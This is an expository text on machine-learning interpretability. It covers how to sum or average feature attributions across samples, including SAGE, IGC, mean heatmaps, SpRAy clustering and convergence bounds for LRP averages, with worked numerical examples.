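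Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of SAGE values over a set of features predicts how well a model can perform with that set. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand sets of features, trained a new model on each, and correlated its performance with the set's total. The correlations were 0.99 for bank marketing, 0.98 for bicycle rentals, 0.96 for credit quality, 0.86 for breast cancer subtypes and 0.49 for handwritten digits. The permutation test, an older method that shuffles one column and records how much worse the model gets, had correlations within about 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer SAGE over this simpler method. The experiment didn't include mean absolute Shapley values. The low correlation for digits resembles the earlier results for single images, where totals over many pixels often predicted joint effects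 poorly.

SAGE stood out more at finding faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank marketing test set, the model's accuracy fell and the month's SAGE value dropped far below its value on the intact data. Mean absolute Shapley values are poorly suited to detecting such errors because their calculation doesn't use the true labels.

A drawback of splitting squared error among features is its unit, which for the bicycle model would be squared rentals. *qshap* (2026), a software package for gradient-boosted decision trees, removes the unit by dividing the contributions by the loss from always predicting the mean. The values then sum to R², the usual measure of how much of the variation in the data a model explains. Each feature's share of R² is the sum of its contributions in the individual samples.

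Shapley effects instead divide the variance of the model's output. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that they are never negative and can be read as percentages of this variance. It cites an argument that importance should never be negative, because it measures information. SAGE values can be negative, but Covert and colleagues prove that they never are for an optimal model with squared error or cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. A clearly negative value is therefore a useful warning about the model or the data. Shapley effects give no such warning in the example, where the noise accounts for 80% of the output's variance.

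### Dividing a correlation

In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) start with what brain researchers want, which is to measure how much a brain region contributes to a prediction and to compare regions they choose. They require the summary for any region to be the sum of its values rather than the maximum, which would be too sensitive to noisy measurements. They also require all the values to sum to a score for how well the model predicts, so that researchers can compare models and tasks. They use the correlation between the predictions and the true outputs as this score.

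Their method, IGC, first computes the Integrated Gradients value of each feature in each sample. It then multiplies this value by how far the sample's true output yₙ lies above or below the average ȳ, and averages over the samples:

IGCⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ IGⱼ(xₙ) · (yₙ − ȳ) / (σ_f σ_y)

where σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true outputs. The values sum to the correlation because, in each sample, the Integrated Gradients values sum to the prediction minus a constant, the average output at the baselines. Constants drop out of the formula, since the differences yₙ − ȳ average to zero.

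Suppose the earlier feature, with values of +2 and −2, is the only one that contributes, and the true outputs are 1 and −1. Both products are 2, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and the feature's IGC value is 1, a perfect correlation. If the true outputs were swapped, it would be −1. The signed mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 2 in both cases, so neither shows whether the feature moves the predictions in the right direction.

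The badly trained model x₁ + 2x₂ shows how much depends on the choice of quantity:

| Quantity divided | Signal x₁ | Noise x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean absolute Shapley value) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance of the output (Shapley effects) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reduction in squared error (SAGE) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Correlation with the true output (IGC) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

IGC gives the noise a value of 0, although removing it would raise the correlation from 0.45 to 1. An IGC value thus measures a feature's contribution to the model's current correlation and doesn't predict what the correlation would be without the feature.

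For their main demonstration, Lelièvre and Chen used brain scans of eight people who had looked at more than 70,000 photographs in all. They trained a network on activity at about 40,000 points of the visual cortex to predict each photograph's contrast and the slope of its frequency spectrum, which describes how the picture's detail is spread over coarse and fine scales. They calculated Integrated Gradients with 32 baselines drawn at random from the data and 32 steps along each path. The predictions had correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 with the true values, and summing the attributions within each brain region divided these correlations among the regions. For contrast, V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, had a large positive total, and its neighbours V2 and V3 had negative totals. For the slope, the contributions were more even, with more weight on later stages.

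Lelièvre and Chen suggest that V2 and V3 have negative totals because they correct an overestimate from V1. A small example shows that a model can do worse without a feature whose total is negative. Let y and n be independent, each 1 or −1, and let the features be x₁ = 2y + n and x₂ = y + n. The model x₁ − x₂ returns y exactly, so its correlation with y is 1, divided into +2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Without x₂, the correlation falls to 0.89. One would have to remove V2 and V3 from the actual network to test whether they play this role there.

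They also applied IGC to a network that predicts brain activity from images. For four points in V1, the resulting maps roughly matched conventional estimates of which part of the visual field each point responds to. On handwritten digits, some of the highest values were where there is usually no ink, such as the centre of a zero. All three applications depend on a position meaning the same thing in every sample, which is true of aligned brain scans but not of ordinary photographs.

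### What the samples must share

Whatever quantity is being divided, the values from different samples must be comparable before they are added. At minimum, they must explain the same output. Adding a pixel's value for "boat" in one image to its value for "sheep" in another gives a total for neither class. The output must be defined the same way for every sample, but it can come from different neurons. For example, the probability of the correct class comes from whichever neuron represents that sample's class.

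Seemingly minor changes in which output is explained can change the attributions. Samek and colleagues explain the class "passenger car" for a picture that also contains a locomotive. The locomotive contributes positively to the raw class score, but negatively to the log-odds of "passenger car" against the other classes, because it is evidence for one of those classes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares explanations of a generated token's raw score (its logit), its log-probability and its probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62, although the model, the prompt and the generated token were the same.

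The values must also be on the same scale. SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model whose logit rises by 1 when feature A is positive and by 100 in the rare cases when feature B is above 1.5. For a sample where neither condition holds, the Shapley values are −0.5 for A and −6.0 for B on the logit scale, but −0.11 and −0.03 on the probability scale, because converting to probabilities shrinks the jump of 100 to at most 0.5. The page recommends the logit scale for adding and subtracting, and the probability scale for people who care only about changes in probability.

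Mixing the two scales can produce a ranking that neither scale supports. Suppose the baseline logit is 0, a probability of 0.5, and the features' effects on the logit simply add up. In sample 1, A adds 1 and B adds 2. In sample 2, A adds 4 and B adds 1. The Shapley values, summed over the two samples, are:

| Scale | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for both samples | 5 | 3 | A |
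| Probabilities for both samples | 0.52 | 0.42 | A |
| Logits for sample 1, probabilities for sample 2 | 1.37 | 2.12 | B |

The mixed total mostly reflects sample 1, whose values are larger only because of their unit. Comparing values between models requires the same care. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares rankings within its linear model and within its neural network, but not the sizes of values across the two.

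Finally, the samples need a common baseline, which can be a single input or one fixed distribution of inputs. Suppose two days both have 20 degrees and 25 km/h of wind. Against a baseline of 10 degrees and 15 km/h, temperature contributes +500 rentals and wind −120. Against a baseline of 30 degrees and 25 km/h, temperature contributes −500 and wind 0. Temperature has the larger effect under either baseline. But if the first day is explained with the first baseline and the second day with the second, temperature totals 0 and wind −120, so only wind appears to matter. This is a realistic risk, since Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline disagreed on the sign of most features. Their checklist for publications includes the baseline, the exact output, whether the values are aggregated, and whether they are signed or absolute.

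Each sample xₙ can have its own baseline bₙ if the summed difference in predictions, Σf(xₙ) − Σf(bₙ), has a clear meaning. The attribution totals divide this difference among the features. For example, a rental company could compare each day with the same date a year earlier. The totals for temperature and wind would then divide the predicted change in rentals from one year to the next.

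## When averages over samples mislead

Averaging attributions across samples can misrepresent the model even when the attributions all explain the same output and use the same scale and baseline. This is easiest to see in mean heatmaps, where each pixel shows the average attribution at that position across many images.

### A mean heatmap that works

In their 2016 comparison of image classifiers, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the LRP heatmaps of boat pictures in landscape format. The Fisher vector classifier's mean heatmap was strongest in the lower part of the frame, where the water usually is, while the neural network's was strongest in the middle, where the boat usually is. The averages confirmed that this difference, already seen in the heatmaps of two typical pictures, held for boat pictures in general.

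The average is informative here because the pictures have the same format and a similar layout. Photographers tend to hold the camera level and put the boat in the middle, so the lower part of the picture nearly always shows water. The mean heatmap for horses was informative for a similar reason. The copyright tag that the Fisher vector classifier relies on sits in the bottom-left corner, so the mean heatmap had a strong spot there.

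### The same position, different content

In most collections of photographs, features do not stay in the same position from one picture to the next. Suppose a classifier relies mainly on a watermark, which appears in a random corner of every picture. In each picture, the watermark has a relevance of 8 and the object in the centre has 3. Over many pictures, each corner averages 2 and the centre averages 3. The mean heatmap therefore peaks at the centre, although the watermark had more relevance in every picture. Adding up the four corner averages gives 8 again, but an analyst would only do this if they already suspected the corners.

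One remedy is to align the samples before averaging. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that researchers register brain scans, which means warping them so that each brain region is in roughly the same place for every person. Attribution maps of registered scans can be averaged, unlike those of unaligned scans.

How precisely one aligns the images also matters. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) compares three ways of averaging heatmaps for face recognition models: without alignment, after aligning the photographs by facial keypoints, and after mapping each heatmap onto a standard face. Mapping onto a standard face gave the best results on all the paper's measures, because small shifts in position add up and blur the average. This method suits faces and brains, which have the same parts in the same arrangement, but not street scenes, which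 have no standard layout.

### Samples with large outputs

Under conservation, each heatmap sums to its sample's output, so the mean heatmap sums to the mean output. An image with a score of 60 therefore contributes 12 times as much to the average as an image with a score of 5. Suppose a model explains ten boat pictures as follows:

| | Hull | Water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine pictures | 4 | 1 | 5 |
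| Tenth picture | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Mean of all ten | 4.1 | 6.4 | 10.5 |

The mean attribution is higher for the water than for the hull, but the water matters more in only one picture in ten. Dividing each map by its score before averaging gives the hull 73% and the water 27%.

Both results are valid. The undivided mean correctly splits the average score, which suits a company that predicts bicycle rentals and wants busy days to count for more. The percentages better show how the model usually recognises boats. The problem is smaller when the output is a probability, because no sample's output can exceed 1.

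Like the Breakout ratio, shares of the score are unstable when positive and negative values nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, the shares are 10,000% and −9,900%, so this one sample would dominate the average. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this, although the results no longer sum to 100%. Replacing the values with ranks also avoids it but discards their sizes.

### An average that fits no sample

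Suppose two models each explain their predictions with two regions, the horse and the tag:

| | Horse | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, half of the samples | 10 | 0 |
| Model A, the other half | 0 | 10 |
| Model A, mean | 5 | 5 |
| Model B, every sample | 5 | 5 |

The means are identical, but model A uses either the horse or the tag for each prediction, never both, so its mean describes none of its predictions. Neither alignment nor rescaling would help here, because the regions are already perfectly aligned and all the scores are equal.

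In a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, a neural network recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the individual heatmaps is strongest at the centre of the image, which shows little more than that photographers centre ships.

### Clustering the heatmaps

To find such strategies, the same study introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups of similar ones. It has four steps and an optional fifth:

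1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every sample of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape, which makes the next step faster and statistically easier.
3. Group the heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that works from the similarity of each pair.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to see whether there are clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.
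5. If desired, plot every heatmap as a point in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together.

The eigenvalues are numbers, one per heatmap, calculated from the table of similarities. In the simplest version of the method, each group that has no similarity to the others produces one eigenvalue of zero. For example, suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups.

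For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse:

- a horse and its rider;
- the source tag (the copyright tag) in portrait pictures;
- wooden hurdles and other things that surround horse riding;
- the source tag in landscape pictures.

Clustering compares whole heatmaps, so it can find patterns that a mean hides. A mean treats each pixel separately and loses the information about which values occur together. In the example above, the heatmaps of model A form two groups that are far apart, while those of model B are all the same. Averaging within a group also avoids diluting its values with those of other pictures. If a fifth of the pictures carry the tag, and the corner where it appears has a relevance of 10 in those pictures and 0 in the rest, the mean within the tagged group is 10. The overall mean is only 2, which could also come from a weak reliance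 on that corner in every picture.

The mean heatmap had already revealed the horse tag, but SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to use padding at the picture borders as evidence for an aeroplane. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the others, and in aeroplane pictures this padding is mostly plain blue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the finding. They had overlooked the problem when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by eye. The outside-inside ratio had not revealed it either, since the neural network in the 2016 study had its lowest ratio on aeroplanes.

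*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, by James Hinns and David Martens, criticizes SpRAy for grouping heatmaps by position rather than meaning, so that a watermark that moves around would produce several clusters. For example, two of the four strategies in the horse result are the same tag in pictures of different formats. SpRAy may also put different strategies in one cluster, for instance if a classifier uses the horse's head in some pictures and the rider in others, and both appear in the middle of the frame.

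*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* adds that clustering offers no statistical test for a whole dataset. The paper's method compares the block rankings of three models with permutation tests, which estimate how often shuffled data would show an equally large difference. But blocks are also defined by position, so this method doesn't solve the problem of content that changes position between images.

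### Averaging by name

Hinns and Martens solve that problem by averaging over image parts with the same name instead of pixels in the same position. A segmentation model finds the parts, and a segment attribution table lists the absolute value of each part's mean attribution, along with the part's size, position and total attribution. In their watermark test, the mark was in a random corner of each zebra picture, so a mean heatmap would have spread its attribution over all four corners.

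Not every image contains every part, so one has to decide what to do about the missing ones. Relative aggregation averages only over the images in which the part was found. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing part as zero. (The name has nothing to do with absolute values.) Suppose a watermark appears in 2 of 10 images, with mean attributions of 0.010 and 0.014, and a head appears in all 10 with 0.004 each time:

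| Part | Images | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 2 | (0.010 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.012 | (0.010 + 0.014) / 10 = 0.0024 |
| Head | 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation and second under absolute aggregation. The relative value measures how strongly the model responds to a watermark when an image contains one, while the absolute value measures how much watermarks matter across the dataset. The absolute value is the relative value multiplied by the share of images that contain the part, here 0.012 · 0.2 = 0.0024.

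The same choice arises with ranks, which Hinns and Martens use so that images with large attribution values don't dominate. In absolute aggregation, a part missing from an image gets the rank after the last part found there. If the watermark ranks first in its two images and the other eight images have five parts each, its average rank is (2 · 1 + 8 · 6) / 10 = 5, although it ranks first whenever it is present. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that absolute aggregation can obscure rare cases, and they print the relative rank and the number of images beside each part.

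Absolute ranks can also make attribution methods seem to agree more than they do. For 100 pictures of Chihuahuas, six methods gave similar rankings of the dog's parts. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement may be misleading, since a part that the segmentation model missed ranks last for every method.

They also tested the tables on photographs of actions that usually take place in the same setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. They compared a model trained on these photographs with one also trained on other settings, and plotted the relative averages for three actions for each model. The person was the most influential part in only one of the six plots. The second model gave the person more weight for all three actions, as one would hope, but still relied heavily on the background.

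Because the tables use absolute values, a part that raises the score in one image and lowers it in another looks like consistent support. The tables can also include only parts that the segmentation model can find and name. They would probably have missed the blue padding around the aeroplanes, which SpRAy found without requiring it to be named.

### Sorting before averaging

Rao and colleagues compare attribution methods using a different kind of grouping, called AggAtt. In their grids of four photographs, the region that should get the attribution is always in the same place. For one position in the grid, they sort a method's heatmaps by the share of positive attribution inside the correct photograph, then average the heatmaps within percentile ranges.

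The ranges at the top and bottom are narrower than those in the middle. Rao and colleagues found that most methods performed consistently on most images but differed markedly in their best and worst cases. If 40 of 2,000 heatmaps fail badly, they make up only 2% of the heatmaps in an overall mean, but a separate average of the worst 2% includes only those 40.

AggAtt requires a known correct region, which an ordinary dataset doesn't provide. Heatmaps with the same score can also be wrong in different ways. If half of them highlight the photograph to the right and half highlight the one below, their average shows both, although no single heatmap does. Sorting would make the top range look better than the bottom one even if a method's heatmaps were random, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the method works better on some images than on others.

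### How many samples are enough

An average over a limited number of samples also contains chance variation. If a pixel's attribution values have a standard deviation of s across independently chosen images, the average over m images has a standard error of s/√m. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many images.

Each mean heatmap in the 2016 study averaged between 47 and 177 images. If a fifth of all horse pictures carry the tag, a random sample of 47 contains about nine tagged pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The strength of the tag in the mean heatmap would vary by about 29% from one sample to the next, even if its relevance were the same in every tagged picture.

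A mean heatmap also has so many pixels that some will stand out by chance. If the true values of all 224 by 224 pixels were zero and the errors were normally distributed, about 135 pixels would still lie more than three standard errors from zero. Isolated bright pixels are therefore weak evidence that the true values there differ from zero.

The standard error requires an estimate of s. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, instead derive a guarantee from the largest and smallest values that an attribution can take. They study averages over altered copies of one image, such as copies with different colours or added noise. The average converges to its expectation, the value one would get from infinitely many copies. If the attribution always lies in a range of width w, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality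 states that

P(|average − expectation| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt² / w²)

To keep the error below t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

m = w² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

copies. With w = 1, an error of at most 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this gives 185 copies. With w = 10 it gives 18,445, because the width is squared. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for every method, so methods differ only in the width.

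### Why weights matter for some methods

For the gradient, the width depends on the model's weights. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of its layers' weights and the slopes of its activation functions. Binder and colleagues' bound is therefore proportional to the product of the layers' weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights in each of ten layers multiplies the bound by 1,024.

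LRP-β is their name for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 + β, which divides positive and negative contributions by separate sums. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and −1, the positive fractions are 2/3 and 1/3 and the negative fraction is 1. Making all the weights 100 times larger changes the contributions to 200, 100 and −100, but the fractions stay the same. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, so the bound depends only on β and the number of layers n:

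- w = 1 if β = 0, which is the positive-only rule;
- w = 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0.

LRP-ε, the basic rule with a stabiliser, lacks this protection because positive and negative contributions share one denominator and can cancel. With contributions of 2, 1 and −3 and a stabiliser of 1, the denominator is 1 and the neuron passes on 2, 1 and −3 times its relevance. If the weights are 100 times larger, the denominator is still 1, but the factors are 200, 100 and −300.

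The bounds for LRP-β also cover region totals, because they come from limits on the sum of all positive values and the sum of all negative values. Under the positive-only rule, any region's total lies between 0 and 1, so 185 copies are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. This guarantee is of little use for single pixels, because the average pixel in a 224 by 224 image has a share of only about 0.00002.

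A bound that does not depend on the weights can still be large. With β = 1 and ten layers, w is 786,432, and the guarantee would require about 100 trillion copies. Binder and colleagues also start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the output f(x), so their values are shares of the prediction. Relevances that sum to f(x) are these shares multiplied by the output, whose size does depend on the weights.

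### What the experiments show

Binder and colleagues tested three image networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they computed two separate averages over 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between them. The closer the two averages are, the faster the method converges. The table gives the median distance for gradient maps divided by the median distance for LRP-β, for a ResNet-50 with 25 colour-altered copies:

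| Rule | Original values | Maps rescaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1,247 | 2.1 |
| β = 1 | 193 | 0.9 |

Nearly all of LRP's apparent advantage over gradients came from differences in scale. Gradients have larger errors partly because their values are larger. After rescaling, the positive-only rule still converged about twice as well as the gradient, but the rule with β = 1 did slightly worse than the gradient. With 100 copies, the β = 1 rule did better than the gradient by a factor of 1.3.

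Binder and colleagues presented a revised version in the Findings track of the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, with more mixed results. According to the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, the gradient beat the rule with β = 1 on all three networks when the copies had added noise and the maps were rescaled. The positive-only rule still beat the gradient, though by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 on the ResNet-50. Both LRP rules converged better than gradient times input in every rescaled comparison. The theory thus supports the positive-only rule well but predicts the ranking of the other methods poorly.

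### From copies to different images

Colour changes and added noise leave every object where it was, so averages over altered copies avoid the alignment problem. Copies of one image also usually differ much less than separate photographs. The experiments therefore don't show how many different images a stable average requires.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the samples to be copies. If one draws images independently from a larger collection and uses the positive-only rule, 185 images are enough to estimate a region's average share to within 0.1, with the same 95% probability. But the inequality only guarantees that the average is close to its expectation, and the expectation may be misleading. For model A, which uses either the horse or the tag, more images bring the average closer to 5 for the horse and 5 for the tag, but these values still describe none of the predictions.

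The images must also be independent, and often they are not. A collection may contain several photographs of the same scene, and consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. For example, the 500 frames from each phase of Breakout all come from a single game, so they provide much less information about the network than 500 frames from separate games would.
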